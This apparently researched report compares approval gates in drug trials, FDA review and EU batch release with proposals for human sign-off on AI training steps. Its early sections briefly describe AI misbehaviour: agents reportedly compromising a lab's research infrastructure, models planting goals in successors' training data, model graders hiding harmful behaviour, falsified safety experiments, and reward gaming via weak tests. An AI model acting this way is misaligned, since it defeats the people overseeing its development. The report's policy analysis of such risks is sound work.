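# Approval Gates in Drug Development, Nuclear Operations and Finance as Models for Human Control of AI Training

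## What a gate is, and which steps of AI training are in question

An approval gate is a point in a process that work may not pass until someone with authority approves it on stated evidence. Drug companies need approval before they first give a new compound to people, and again before each finished batch of medicine leaves the factory. Nuclear operators put gates before actions that no single person should be able to carry out, and banks put them before money leaves an account. Since 2024, some AI researchers have argued that companies training the most capable AI models also need gates, so that certain steps in making a model wait for a human decision even where models do most of the surrounding work.

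### The parts of a gate

The name "gate" comes from Robert Cooper's "Stage-Gate" method of product development, in which managers meet at the end of each stage and decide whether to keep funding a new product or drop it. Cooper devised it in the 1980s to keep companies from spending money on products that nobody would buy, rather than to improve safety.

Whoever sets up a safety gate has to settle five things: which step it blocks, what evidence the decision rests on, who decides, what happens if nobody decides, and what happens to people who bypass it. In many towns, for example, a builder may not plaster over new cables until a municipal inspector has seen them. The gate blocks the closing of the wall, which is a sensible step to block because plaster would hide the cables. The evidence is the open wall and the electrician's test readings. The inspector decides, and her pay comes from the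 town rather than the builder. If she doesn't turn up, the wall stays open, which costs the builder money and gives him a motive to go ahead without her. If he does, the town can make him tear off the plaster.

The rule for what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond is easy to overlook. An overworked reviewer creates a queue if work must wait for approval, but if work proceeds by default, some of it goes through unexamined while the process seems from a distance to be running smoothly. A gate that works by default approval can become hollow, meaning that it still exists on paper but no longer stops work that should stop. A durable gate continues to stop unfit work under pressure of time, money or habit.

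Gates also differ in what the people who staff them must do. In clinical trials, nobody knows at the outset whether the drug is safe, so researchers give it to a few people first and wait for results before each expansion of the group. Batch release guards against faults in individual batches of a medicine that has already been approved. In the EU, a named professional, the Qualified Person, must certify every batch before it is released. Nuclear operators have two people act together, each able to detect a wrong act by the other, to protect against one person's error or malice. Finance departments divide a task among several people. One authorises a payment, another has custody of the money, and others record and reconcile the transactions, so a thief would need to control more than one of those jobs to hide the theft.

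"A human must approve" could mean that somebody reads test results before more people use a model, or that somebody signs off each saved version of it. It could also mean that two engineers must both consent before a run starts, or that the team that trains a model is barred from testing it. These rules would fail in different ways.

### How a model comes into being

The AI models in question are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a text into a prediction of what should follow. Training is the search for good weights. Staff first collect text, code and images, filter them and remove duplicates. Increasingly, they also have existing models write new material. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) singles out this synthetic data as a route for sabotage, because a model with its own goals could plant dangerous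 knowledge or goals in the data used to train its successors.

Pretraining comes next. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next fragment. The penalty is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. A large pretraining run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, during which the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

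A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much good at carrying out tasks. To train it to do so, engineers design rewards and graders. A reward is a score for an attempt at a task, and a grader is the program, or another AI model, that gives the score. For a programming task, the grader might run a set of tests on the code. Small design choices have large effects, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, whether or not its makers wanted it. If the tests check only that an output file exists, an empty file gets full marks. Clymer and colleagues see another opportunity for sabotage when the grader is itself a model, because it could fail to report harmful behaviour in the model it is judging.

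In the reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts each task many times, the graders score the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Many of these tasks have the model run code and use tools, so it acts on real computers long before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company discovered that agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service in which training tasks run.

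Throughout this process, evaluators measure what checkpoints and finished models can do and how they behave. Most imaginable gates would use their results as evidence, so a falsified safety experiment, another item on Clymer and colleagues' list, would damage every later decision that relied on it.

If the results satisfy the developer, it deploys the system internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They point out that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first, and perhaps only internally, and they judged that governance of this stage appeared to be absent. The developer may later release the system to the public through a website, through a paid programming interface, or by publishing the weights, which nobody can recall.

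The step that worries people most is using a model to build its successor, which comes between internal deployment and release. It is not really a separate step, because the model writes some of its successor's code, generates some of its data, drafts its graders and monitors its training runs. This work is spread across all the other steps, so there is no single point at which to place a gate.

### How much of this work AI does

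Nearly all the public evidence on this question comes from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its stock-market prospectus puts Claude's share of contributions in September above 90%. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company neither defines a "contribution" nor discloses how much of the code is used without human editing, and that no third party has verified the internal records behind the number. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high figure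 because it sells a coding tool.

For research and development as a whole, of which code is only a part, Anthropic uses a scale by the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the model "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. This too is a company's rating of its own work, based on internal messages and documents.

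OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio counts work handed to agents, not researchers replaced. OpenAI's data support this, since more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

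One outside check comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but this figure was very uncertain. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that staff still used the models mainly as assistants, and that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. He also summarised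 METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The numbers are uncertain, but they consistently suggest that models carry out the work and people make the decisions. OpenAI states that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### The proposal to reserve some steps

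Apart from the approval rules that laboratories now apply to some steps, people keep these decisions largely because models are still worse at them. Anthropic reports a large remaining gap in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, but also signs that the gap may narrow. Its researchers asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when a colleague had gone off on a detour. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64% of the time. The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments where the human had room to improve and had another copy of Claude judge the answers. Still, if people keep control only because models are worse at these decisions, that control will last only until the models catch up.

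The proposal would reserve particular steps for humans by rule, even when a model could take them faster or better. The rule cannot sensibly cover every action. According to Mint's account of Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents are at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or over 370 a second. Anthropic's automated monitor checks each action before it happens and escalates about 50 cases a week to people. Reserving steps for humans therefore means choosing a few and accepting some delay at those steps. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

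The idea can be traced fairly clearly to a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that AI systems should not do. One is to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", a rule that also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

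The default is clear, since approval must be explicit and silence means no. The signatories also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. For enforcement, they proposed making access to global markets depend on national rules that meet a common standard. But the blocked step is very broad. Read strictly, it includes much of the code that Claude now writes for Anthropic. "Human approval" also doesn't specify whether the approver is the engineer who launched the agent, her manager, a safety officer or a regulator. A later text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, partly answers this by requiring developers to make their case to domestic authorities. "Assistance" is a separate requirement, because a manager who clicks a button to start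 a run that agents designed, coded and scheduled has approved it without assisting.

The step that needs approval can also be defined too narrowly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on one model, Astra, to more secure research environments. The following week the chips allocated to RL work on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI had good reason to single out Astra, because it suspected the model had dangerous hacking abilities, but a gate on one model evidently does not slow training in general.

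Clymer and colleagues took up the Beijing red line in a paper a year after the meeting. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking, and it states that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. The group agreed on two thresholds by which safeguards should be in place. The first is when AI agents automate most internal research and engineering, which the paper defines as the point where giving up the agents would reduce a laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The second is when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, e.g. within a year, with little computing power and help from a handful of people.

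The group recommended that, before the first threshold, developers thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe, and be able to detect agents misusing computing power, for instance to start unauthorised training runs. Before the second, developers should be ready to disclose catastrophic risks rapidly to their governments and to protect critical software from theft. These measures would help an approver, but they don't specify who that person is, what they must have seen, or what happens if they refuse. The paper describes its thresholds as non-binding communication tools.

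Others have looked for those answers in older industries. Stix and colleagues studied the rules for handling pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides inside the organisations that develop them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring government approval before a company may train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it, and they draw on the US regulators of aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They choose the drug regulator as the example to follow for gating development, as opposed to certifying a finished product, because it deals with a company at every stage from laboratory research to monitoring after sale.

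## Phased clinical trials: evidence before wider exposure

Mark and Scher use the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their example of a drug regulator. The FDA decides whether a company may test a new drug on people and, usually years later, whether the company may sell it. In between, the company runs three phases of trials, because animal tests cannot fully predict how a drug will behave in humans.

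### How thalidomide changed the default

Until 1962, a 1938 law let an American drug company start selling a new drug if it had sent the FDA evidence that the drug was safe and the agency raised no objection within 60 days. The company did not have to show that the drug worked, and it could send experimental tablets to doctors without telling the FDA.

In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative on the German market since 1957 that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. She thought the safety data were thin, and her doubts grew after she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in long-term users. The drug could go on sale if the FDA did not act within 60 days, so she repeatedly declared the application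 incomplete, which restarted the clock each time, while the company complained to her superiors.

In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. It harmed an estimated 10,000 children worldwide. Seventeen of the recorded cases were in the United States. Some of those children's mothers had taken tablets that the drug company Merrell gave to more than a thousand doctors for supposed trials.

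Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments the following year. Senator Estes Kefauver had campaigned for years against overpriced and useless drugs, and the thalidomide scandal brought him the votes. Since then, a company has had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug, however long that takes, and to supply "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug works. It must also notify the FDA before testing on humans, and the doctors who run its trials must seek their subjects' consent. The effectiveness requirement would not have kept thalidomide out, because the drug worked as a sedative, but the approval requirement would have let a reviewer with Kelsey's doubts act on them without a procedural trick.

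### Permission to begin

Under Part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the current sequence starts when a company (the "sponsor") files an investigational new drug application, or IND. The application contains results from animal studies, a description of how the company makes the drug, the plan for the first trial and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it. The trial may start after 30 days if the FDA has not objected.

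A sponsor can still begin first tests of a drug in humans if the FDA does not object, a default that Congress abolished for sales. The default is less dangerous for these tests than for sales because they expose few people and the FDA can stop them at any time. The sponsor also needs explicit approval from an institutional review board, a committee that examines the ethics of research on people.

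The FDA stops a trial by imposing a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), defines as an order to delay a proposed investigation or suspend an ongoing one. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, nobody may receive the drug in a proposed study under hold. In an ongoing study, the sponsor may not give the drug to new subjects, and existing patients should stop taking it unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety. Without such an order, the FDA's comments on a sponsor's trial plans are only advice, so sponsors can tell which comments are binding.

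The FDA can put a first-phase trial on hold for reasons that include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, investigators who lack the training for the work, and an application with too little information to judge the risk. The FDA can therefore stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous.

The FDA can impose a hold for poor scientific design only in later phases. When it wrote these rules in 1987, one commenter objected that nobody can judge a study's safety without judging whether it makes scientific sense, while others wanted design removed as a ground altogether. The FDA kept the distinction, as it explained in *New Drug, Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. A badly designed large trial exposes hundreds of patients without answering its question, while a first trial with the same flaw wastes the time of only a few people.

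Before imposing a hold, the FDA must try to settle the matter with the sponsor. The FDA reports that discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients. Once a hold is in place, the agency must answer a sponsor's complete response within 30 days, but the trial may not resume until the FDA gives notice, even if the agency misses that deadline. If the problems persist, the agency can terminate the IND. The sponsor must then end every trial under it and recall or otherwise dispose of all unused supplies, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

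### From twenty people to several thousand

Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers raise the dose gradually to see how the body processes the drug and what side effects appear. In Phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred, to find out whether it seems to work and what its common short-term risks are. Phase 3 tests the drug in several hundred to several thousand patients to determine whether its benefits outweigh its risks. eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* defines the phases this way and adds that they may overlap. Larger trials are also more likely to reveal rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 80 people has about an 8% chance of including at least one case, and a trial of 3,000 has about a 95% chance.

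The FDA does not formally approve a drug's move from one phase to the next. Once an investigational new drug application is in effect, a sponsor may begin a further trial as soon as it has sent the agency the plan and an ethics board has approved the plan. The sponsor mostly decides for itself whether to continue, knowing that the FDA can impose a hold and will later judge the results.

The sponsor and the FDA reach agreement mainly at the end-of-Phase-2 meeting, which the sponsor may request before it commits money to large trials. They discuss whether it is safe to continue and whether the planned trials would prove what the sponsor needs to prove, and the FDA keeps minutes. If the sponsor then runs the trials as agreed, the agency presumes that their design is good enough for approval unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise. This protects the sponsor from the agency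 changing its mind and settles what counts as success before anyone has seen the results.

In July 2026, that understanding failed publicly for Capricor, which had developed a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. The company believed that the FDA supported its statistical plan, but at a meeting of the agency's outside advisers, the two disagreed over which plan to review and even which outcome to focus on, as BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability* recounts. The advisers voted 9–3 against approval.

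While a large trial runs, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo. Sponsors therefore commonly appoint an independent data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians to check whether the drug is killing people. Only the committee sees the results by treatment group, and it can recommend stopping the trial. The law requires a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent. Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If the committee tested for a benefit five times at the usual 5% threshold, a useless drug would appear to have an effect in about 14% of trials, so statisticians set much stricter thresholds for the early checks.

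The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example of such a committee at work. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasonably believing that these beats preceded sudden death. The monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs in 1989. Both suppressed the irregular beats, but Echt and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

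After Phase 3, the sponsor applies to sell the drug. FDA staff examine the trial data, often rerunning the analyses, and inspect factories and trial sites. They sometimes consult an advisory committee, whose vote does not bind them. The agency then approves the drug or writes to the company explaining why it cannot. Approval covers the product, but each manufactured batch still needs its own release.

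### What passes, and what passes by luck

The industry tracks how many drugs pass each step. The bottom row of the table is the product of the four rates above it. Multiplying them doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each rate covers only the programmes that passed the previous step.

| Step | 2011–2020 | 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 52% | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 29% | 28.0% |
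| Phase 3 to application | 58% | 55.0% |
| Application to approval | 91% | 91.8% |
| All four steps | about 8% | 6.7% |

The later figures come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which covers 10,954 programmes, each pairing one drug with one disease. The FDA rejects fewer than one in ten of the applications it receives for final review, and nearly all failed programmes end earlier, when companies drop them. Some are dropped for reasons other than safety or efficacy, and Chancellor names a lack of market potential as a leading cause. But a company that expects a strict review has good reason to abandon weak drugs before paying for one. The success rate in Phase 1 fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs of efficacy in that phase and stop sooner. A high pass rate at the final gate is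 therefore poor evidence that the gate is ineffective.

For decades the FDA usually expected two successful Phase 3 trials. Eyewire's *FDA Officially Shifts to One Trial Standard for New Drug Approvals* explains that this was to guard against a trial succeeding by chance. By convention, a trial counts as positive if a useless drug would do as well or better no more than 2.5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625) of passing two independent trials.

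Requiring a second trial also keeps out some effective drugs. Suppose that 1,000 drugs reach Phase 3, that half of them work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, about 12 useless drugs and 450 effective ones pass. With two, an average of 0.3 useless drugs and 405 effective ones pass. A sponsor can pay for a third trial, which may let some of the other 95 effective drugs pass. A single trial twice as large, with the threshold set at 1 in 1,600, would stop as many useless drugs as two trials and still pass about 450 effective ones.

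A single trial, however large, cannot reveal its own defects. If the staff at its largest hospital guess who is on the drug and rate those patients more favorably, adding patients will only make the wrong result look more certain. A second team working at other hospitals might not repeat the mistake. The 1-in-1,600 figure assumes that the two trials fail independently, which they will not if both use the same flawed measure of success.

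### Harm to the first volunteers

Some of the gravest failures in early trials involved the interval between doses, which regulators had largely left to the people running the trial. On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, staff gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, which the German company TeGenero hoped would calm the immune system. The dose per kilogram was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. Staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes the men began to fall ill as their immune systems released a flood of inflammatory signals, and all six went into multiple organ failure. All survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

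The British regulator had authorised the Northwick Park trial, and its investigators found no contamination or dosing error. The antibody itself caused the harm, because human immune cells respond to it differently from those of monkeys. An expert group under Gordon Duff recommended that researchers dose the first volunteers one at a time, with enough time between them to see a reaction. If the staff had waited a day after the first man, one person would have fallen ill instead of six. The group also recommended that researchers choosing a starting dose consider the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, instead of relying on the largest dose that animals tolerate. The European Medicines Agency included both recommendations in its 2007 guideline.

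Staggered dosing did not prevent the next disaster, in Rennes in January 2016. The French firm Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a compound from the Portuguese company Bial, by giving successive groups of volunteers higher daily doses. On the evening of 10 January, a man in the 50-milligram group went to hospital after his fifth dose. The next morning, staff gave the drug to the other five volunteers in his group without first checking on his condition. The man died a week later, and several of the others suffered neurological damage.

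French inspectors criticised Biotrial for giving those doses, for not telling the five what had happened so that they could reconsider taking part, and for taking three days to alert the authorities after it stopped the trial. A scientific committee also faulted the jump from 20 to 50 milligrams, since much lower doses already blocked the target enzyme almost completely. The trial plan allowed for a pause, but news of the hospitalised volunteer's condition did not reach the person who decided on the next dose. The European agency revised its guideline in 2017 and asked for clearer rules on when to stop and who reviews the data before each dose increase.

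### Deadlines, surrogates and shorter reviews

At the marketing stage, the main pressure on the FDA is time. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. If it misses a date, the drug is not automatically approved, but the delay embarrasses the agency and complicates the next renewal of the fees.

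In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline. For drugs approved in the last two months before it, the odds that a company would later withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times those for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a later severe warning on the label were 4.4 times as high. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

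FDA staff replied that the study's data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no significant link. Carpenter's group corrected its data and stood by the main finding, and in 2012 he and other colleagues again reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. These studies were not randomized, and difficult applications may simply take longer to review. Still, the bunching of approvals before deadlines is hard to dispute, and it is what one would expect if reviewers sometimes approved drugs to meet a deadline despite unresolved doubts.

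A second kind of pressure affects what evidence the FDA requires before approval, rather than when it decides. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, a company may show an effect on a surrogate that is expected to predict a benefit to patients, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm the benefit after the drug is on sale. This gives patients with fatal diseases access to drugs years earlier. If the surrogate fails to predict a benefit, as the suppression of irregular heartbeats did, many people take a useless or harmful drug during a long confirmatory trial.

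The FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, even though its advisers did not accept the main evidence that it worked. Biogen ran two large trials of identical design and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. After analysing more data, the company found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The following June the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. Three advisers resigned. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 without completing the confirmatory trial.

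Later drugs that clear amyloid have modestly slowed decline, so amyloid reduction was a plausible surrogate. The FDA's procedure is harder to defend. A second trial is meant to test whether the first result holds up, and here the two trials disagreed. After seeing those results, the FDA changed the basis for approval from slowed decline to amyloid reduction. A congressional investigation also found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen to prepare the case for the advisers.

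In June 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary launched "national priority vouchers", which cut the target review time from the usual 10 to 12 months to one or two. Companies could not transfer the vouchers, which were for products matching one of five national priorities (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). A council of political appointees oversaw the reviews. The agency awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs. The scheme saved eight months or more for several of them, according to Wingrove and Abutaleb in *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*.

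Critics worried at least as much about who made the decisions as about speed. They feared favouritism toward companies that met President Trump's demands, for instance by lowering prices. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a professor of health policy, told Wingrove and Abutaleb that the scheme carried a serious risk of political influence and perhaps little benefit, since many of the drugs could have qualified for other fast routes. The council went dormant after Makary left in May 2026. Companies can still apply but their applications don't advance, according to an anonymous source in BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The FDA maintains that work under the pilot continues. It is too early to know whether the quick approvals will lead to more safety problems.

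In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's centre for biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the default would be one adequate and well-controlled trial "combined with confirmatory evidence", instead of two trials. They argued that one high-quality trial can now give a better answer, BioPharma Dive reports. This is a modest change, because Congress has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997, and companies developing cancer drugs often run only one. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication critical of the policy, makes the same point. Under the new default, a sponsor adds supporting evidence, such as findings from a related disease or an animal model, and need not meet the stricter threshold that would keep the odds of a false positive at 1 in 1,600. How much protection remains depends on how closely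 reviewers examine that evidence.

In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. The FDA usually publishes a draft and invites comments. It did so in June, with a non-binding draft on when one trial may suffice (summarised in Mondaq's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*). Kyle Diamantas, acting commissioner after Makary, has backtracked on policies Makary issued in journals, according to the headline of RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*, so the standing of the new default is unsettled.

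A gate also depends on who staffs it. The FDA lost about 3,500 employees in early 2025, and at least ten people held the top posts in its two main review units between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. In February 2026 the agency rejected REGENXBIO's gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, but a few months later new leaders judged the existing data sufficient for the company to seek accelerated approval, BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* reports. One of those judgements was presumably wrong. On 1 December the agency got another acting head, Sara Brenner, and Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before the president's term ends.

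### The cost of delay

Critics of strict gates argue that waiting kills people too. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs from about 40 a year to about 16 without noticeably reducing the share of useless ones. He estimated the net loss to consumers as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that several useful medicines had reached Britain years before the United States, and called the delay the "drug lag". Later critics added that officials who want to avoid blame will delay too much, because patients harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can testify before Congress, while those who die waiting for a good one seldom know it existed.

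Defenders of the FDA dispute the size of the loss. New drugs also became scarcer in other countries in the 1960s, so the amendments cannot account for the whole fall, and a count of new chemicals does not measure how much good each one does. The older market was also worse than Peltzman's estimate suggests. The FDA later reviewed drugs it had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Britain's earlier access to new drugs also brought harm as well as benefit. Practolol, a heart drug that Americans could not get, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings before its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s.

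The lag at the review stage has since largely closed. Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that the FDA's median review time for new drugs over the preceding decade was 322 days, compared with 366 for the European regulator and 393 for Canada's. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. Carpenter found trouble near the deadlines under the same system, but both findings can be true because extra reviewers can shorten the average review without making it worse, while a fixed date can still rush the hard cases at the end.

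Whether the FDA is too strict or too lax may depend on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting a good one for each disease they studied. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, they calculated that the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug would be around 25%, ten times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, the best limit was between 1% and 2%, stricter than current practice. These figures depend on how one values the two errors, but however one values them, a uniform limit will almost always be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others.

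The argument today is about competition. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* that US trials continue to lose ground to China. In June 2026 the health department responded with a programme called Operation TrialBlazer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) lists, as one part of the programme, a proposed pilot to shorten the start-up of first-in-human trials. The volunteers in London and Rennes were harmed at that stage. Cutting weeks of contracts and duplicate forms would not endanger volunteers, but cutting the time reviewers spend on starting doses and the intervals between doses might.

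## Batch release by a Qualified Person

When a regulator approves a drug, it approves a recipe, a set of factories and a list of tests. A batch made to that recipe can still be contaminated, too weak or packed in the wrong box. In the European Union, every batch therefore stays in quarantine until a Qualified Person (QP), a scientist on the manufacturer's staff or under contract to it, certifies that its production and testing met the terms of the approval.

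Testing the finished product is not enough, because most tests destroy the sample, so only some of a batch can be tested. If 1% of the vials in a batch are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20 of them, it has about an 82% chance of missing the contamination (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). In 1971 a steriliser at a British factory failed to heat some bottles of intravenous glucose solution properly. The temperature recorder showed a problem, but staff thought the recorder was broken, and sample bottles passed the sterility test. The following year the solution probably contributed to five deaths at a hospital in Plymouth. A person who compared the temperature chart with the test results could have stopped that batch. The European Community gave this job to the Qualified Person in a 1975 directive.

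### Who may certify a batch

Under the current rules, set out in Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council (2001), a business must have the services of at least one QP to obtain a licence to manufacture or import medicines. Article 48 requires those services to be available "permanently and continuously". A licence holder with the necessary qualifications may act as their own QP, so the law does not require the certifier to be independent of the business.

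Article 49 normally requires a QP to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, such as analytical chemistry, microbiology and toxicology. A QP also needs two years of practical experience analysing and checking medicines at a licensed manufacturer, or less after a longer degree. Article 50 let people already doing the job when the 1975 rules took effect continue without these qualifications.

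Under Article 51, the QP must ensure that the manufacturer has made and checked each batch in line with national law and the marketing authorisation (the regulator's permission to sell the product). For a batch from outside the EU, the QP must also ensure that a laboratory in a member state has fully analysed it and measured the amount of every active substance. The QP then certifies the batch in a register, which must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

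The manufacturer pays the QP, but the state controls her right to practise. Article 52 of the directive requires member states to enforce the QP's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. It also lets them suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. A QP under pressure to sign can therefore point out that her career is at stake. France also requires its equivalent of the QP, the *pharmacien responsable*, to hold a senior management post, which makes a refusal harder to overrule.

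The EU has agreed to replace the directive, but its articles still apply. The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* reports that Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026. According to CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*, Parliament and the Council still had to sign and publish the new directive, which enters into force 20 days after publication. Member states then have 24 months to write it into national law, so it should apply fully in 2028, according to Mondaq's *Movement On The Pharma Package*.

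The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February puts the QP rules in Articles 151 to 154 and the qualifications in an annex. The final numbers may differ slightly, since the data protection articles moved from 80 and 81 in that text to 83 and 84 in the revised text that Mondaq's *EU Pharmaceutical Package* (2026) describes. The basic duties stay the same. A suspension will cover every manufacturing licence under which the QP works, which matters for freelance QPs with several clients. Where a company makes medicines at small satellite sites, the QP of the central site must also supervise those sites and visit them periodically.

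### From production record to certificate

The directive gives little detail on how a QP should reach a decision. That detail is in the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines.

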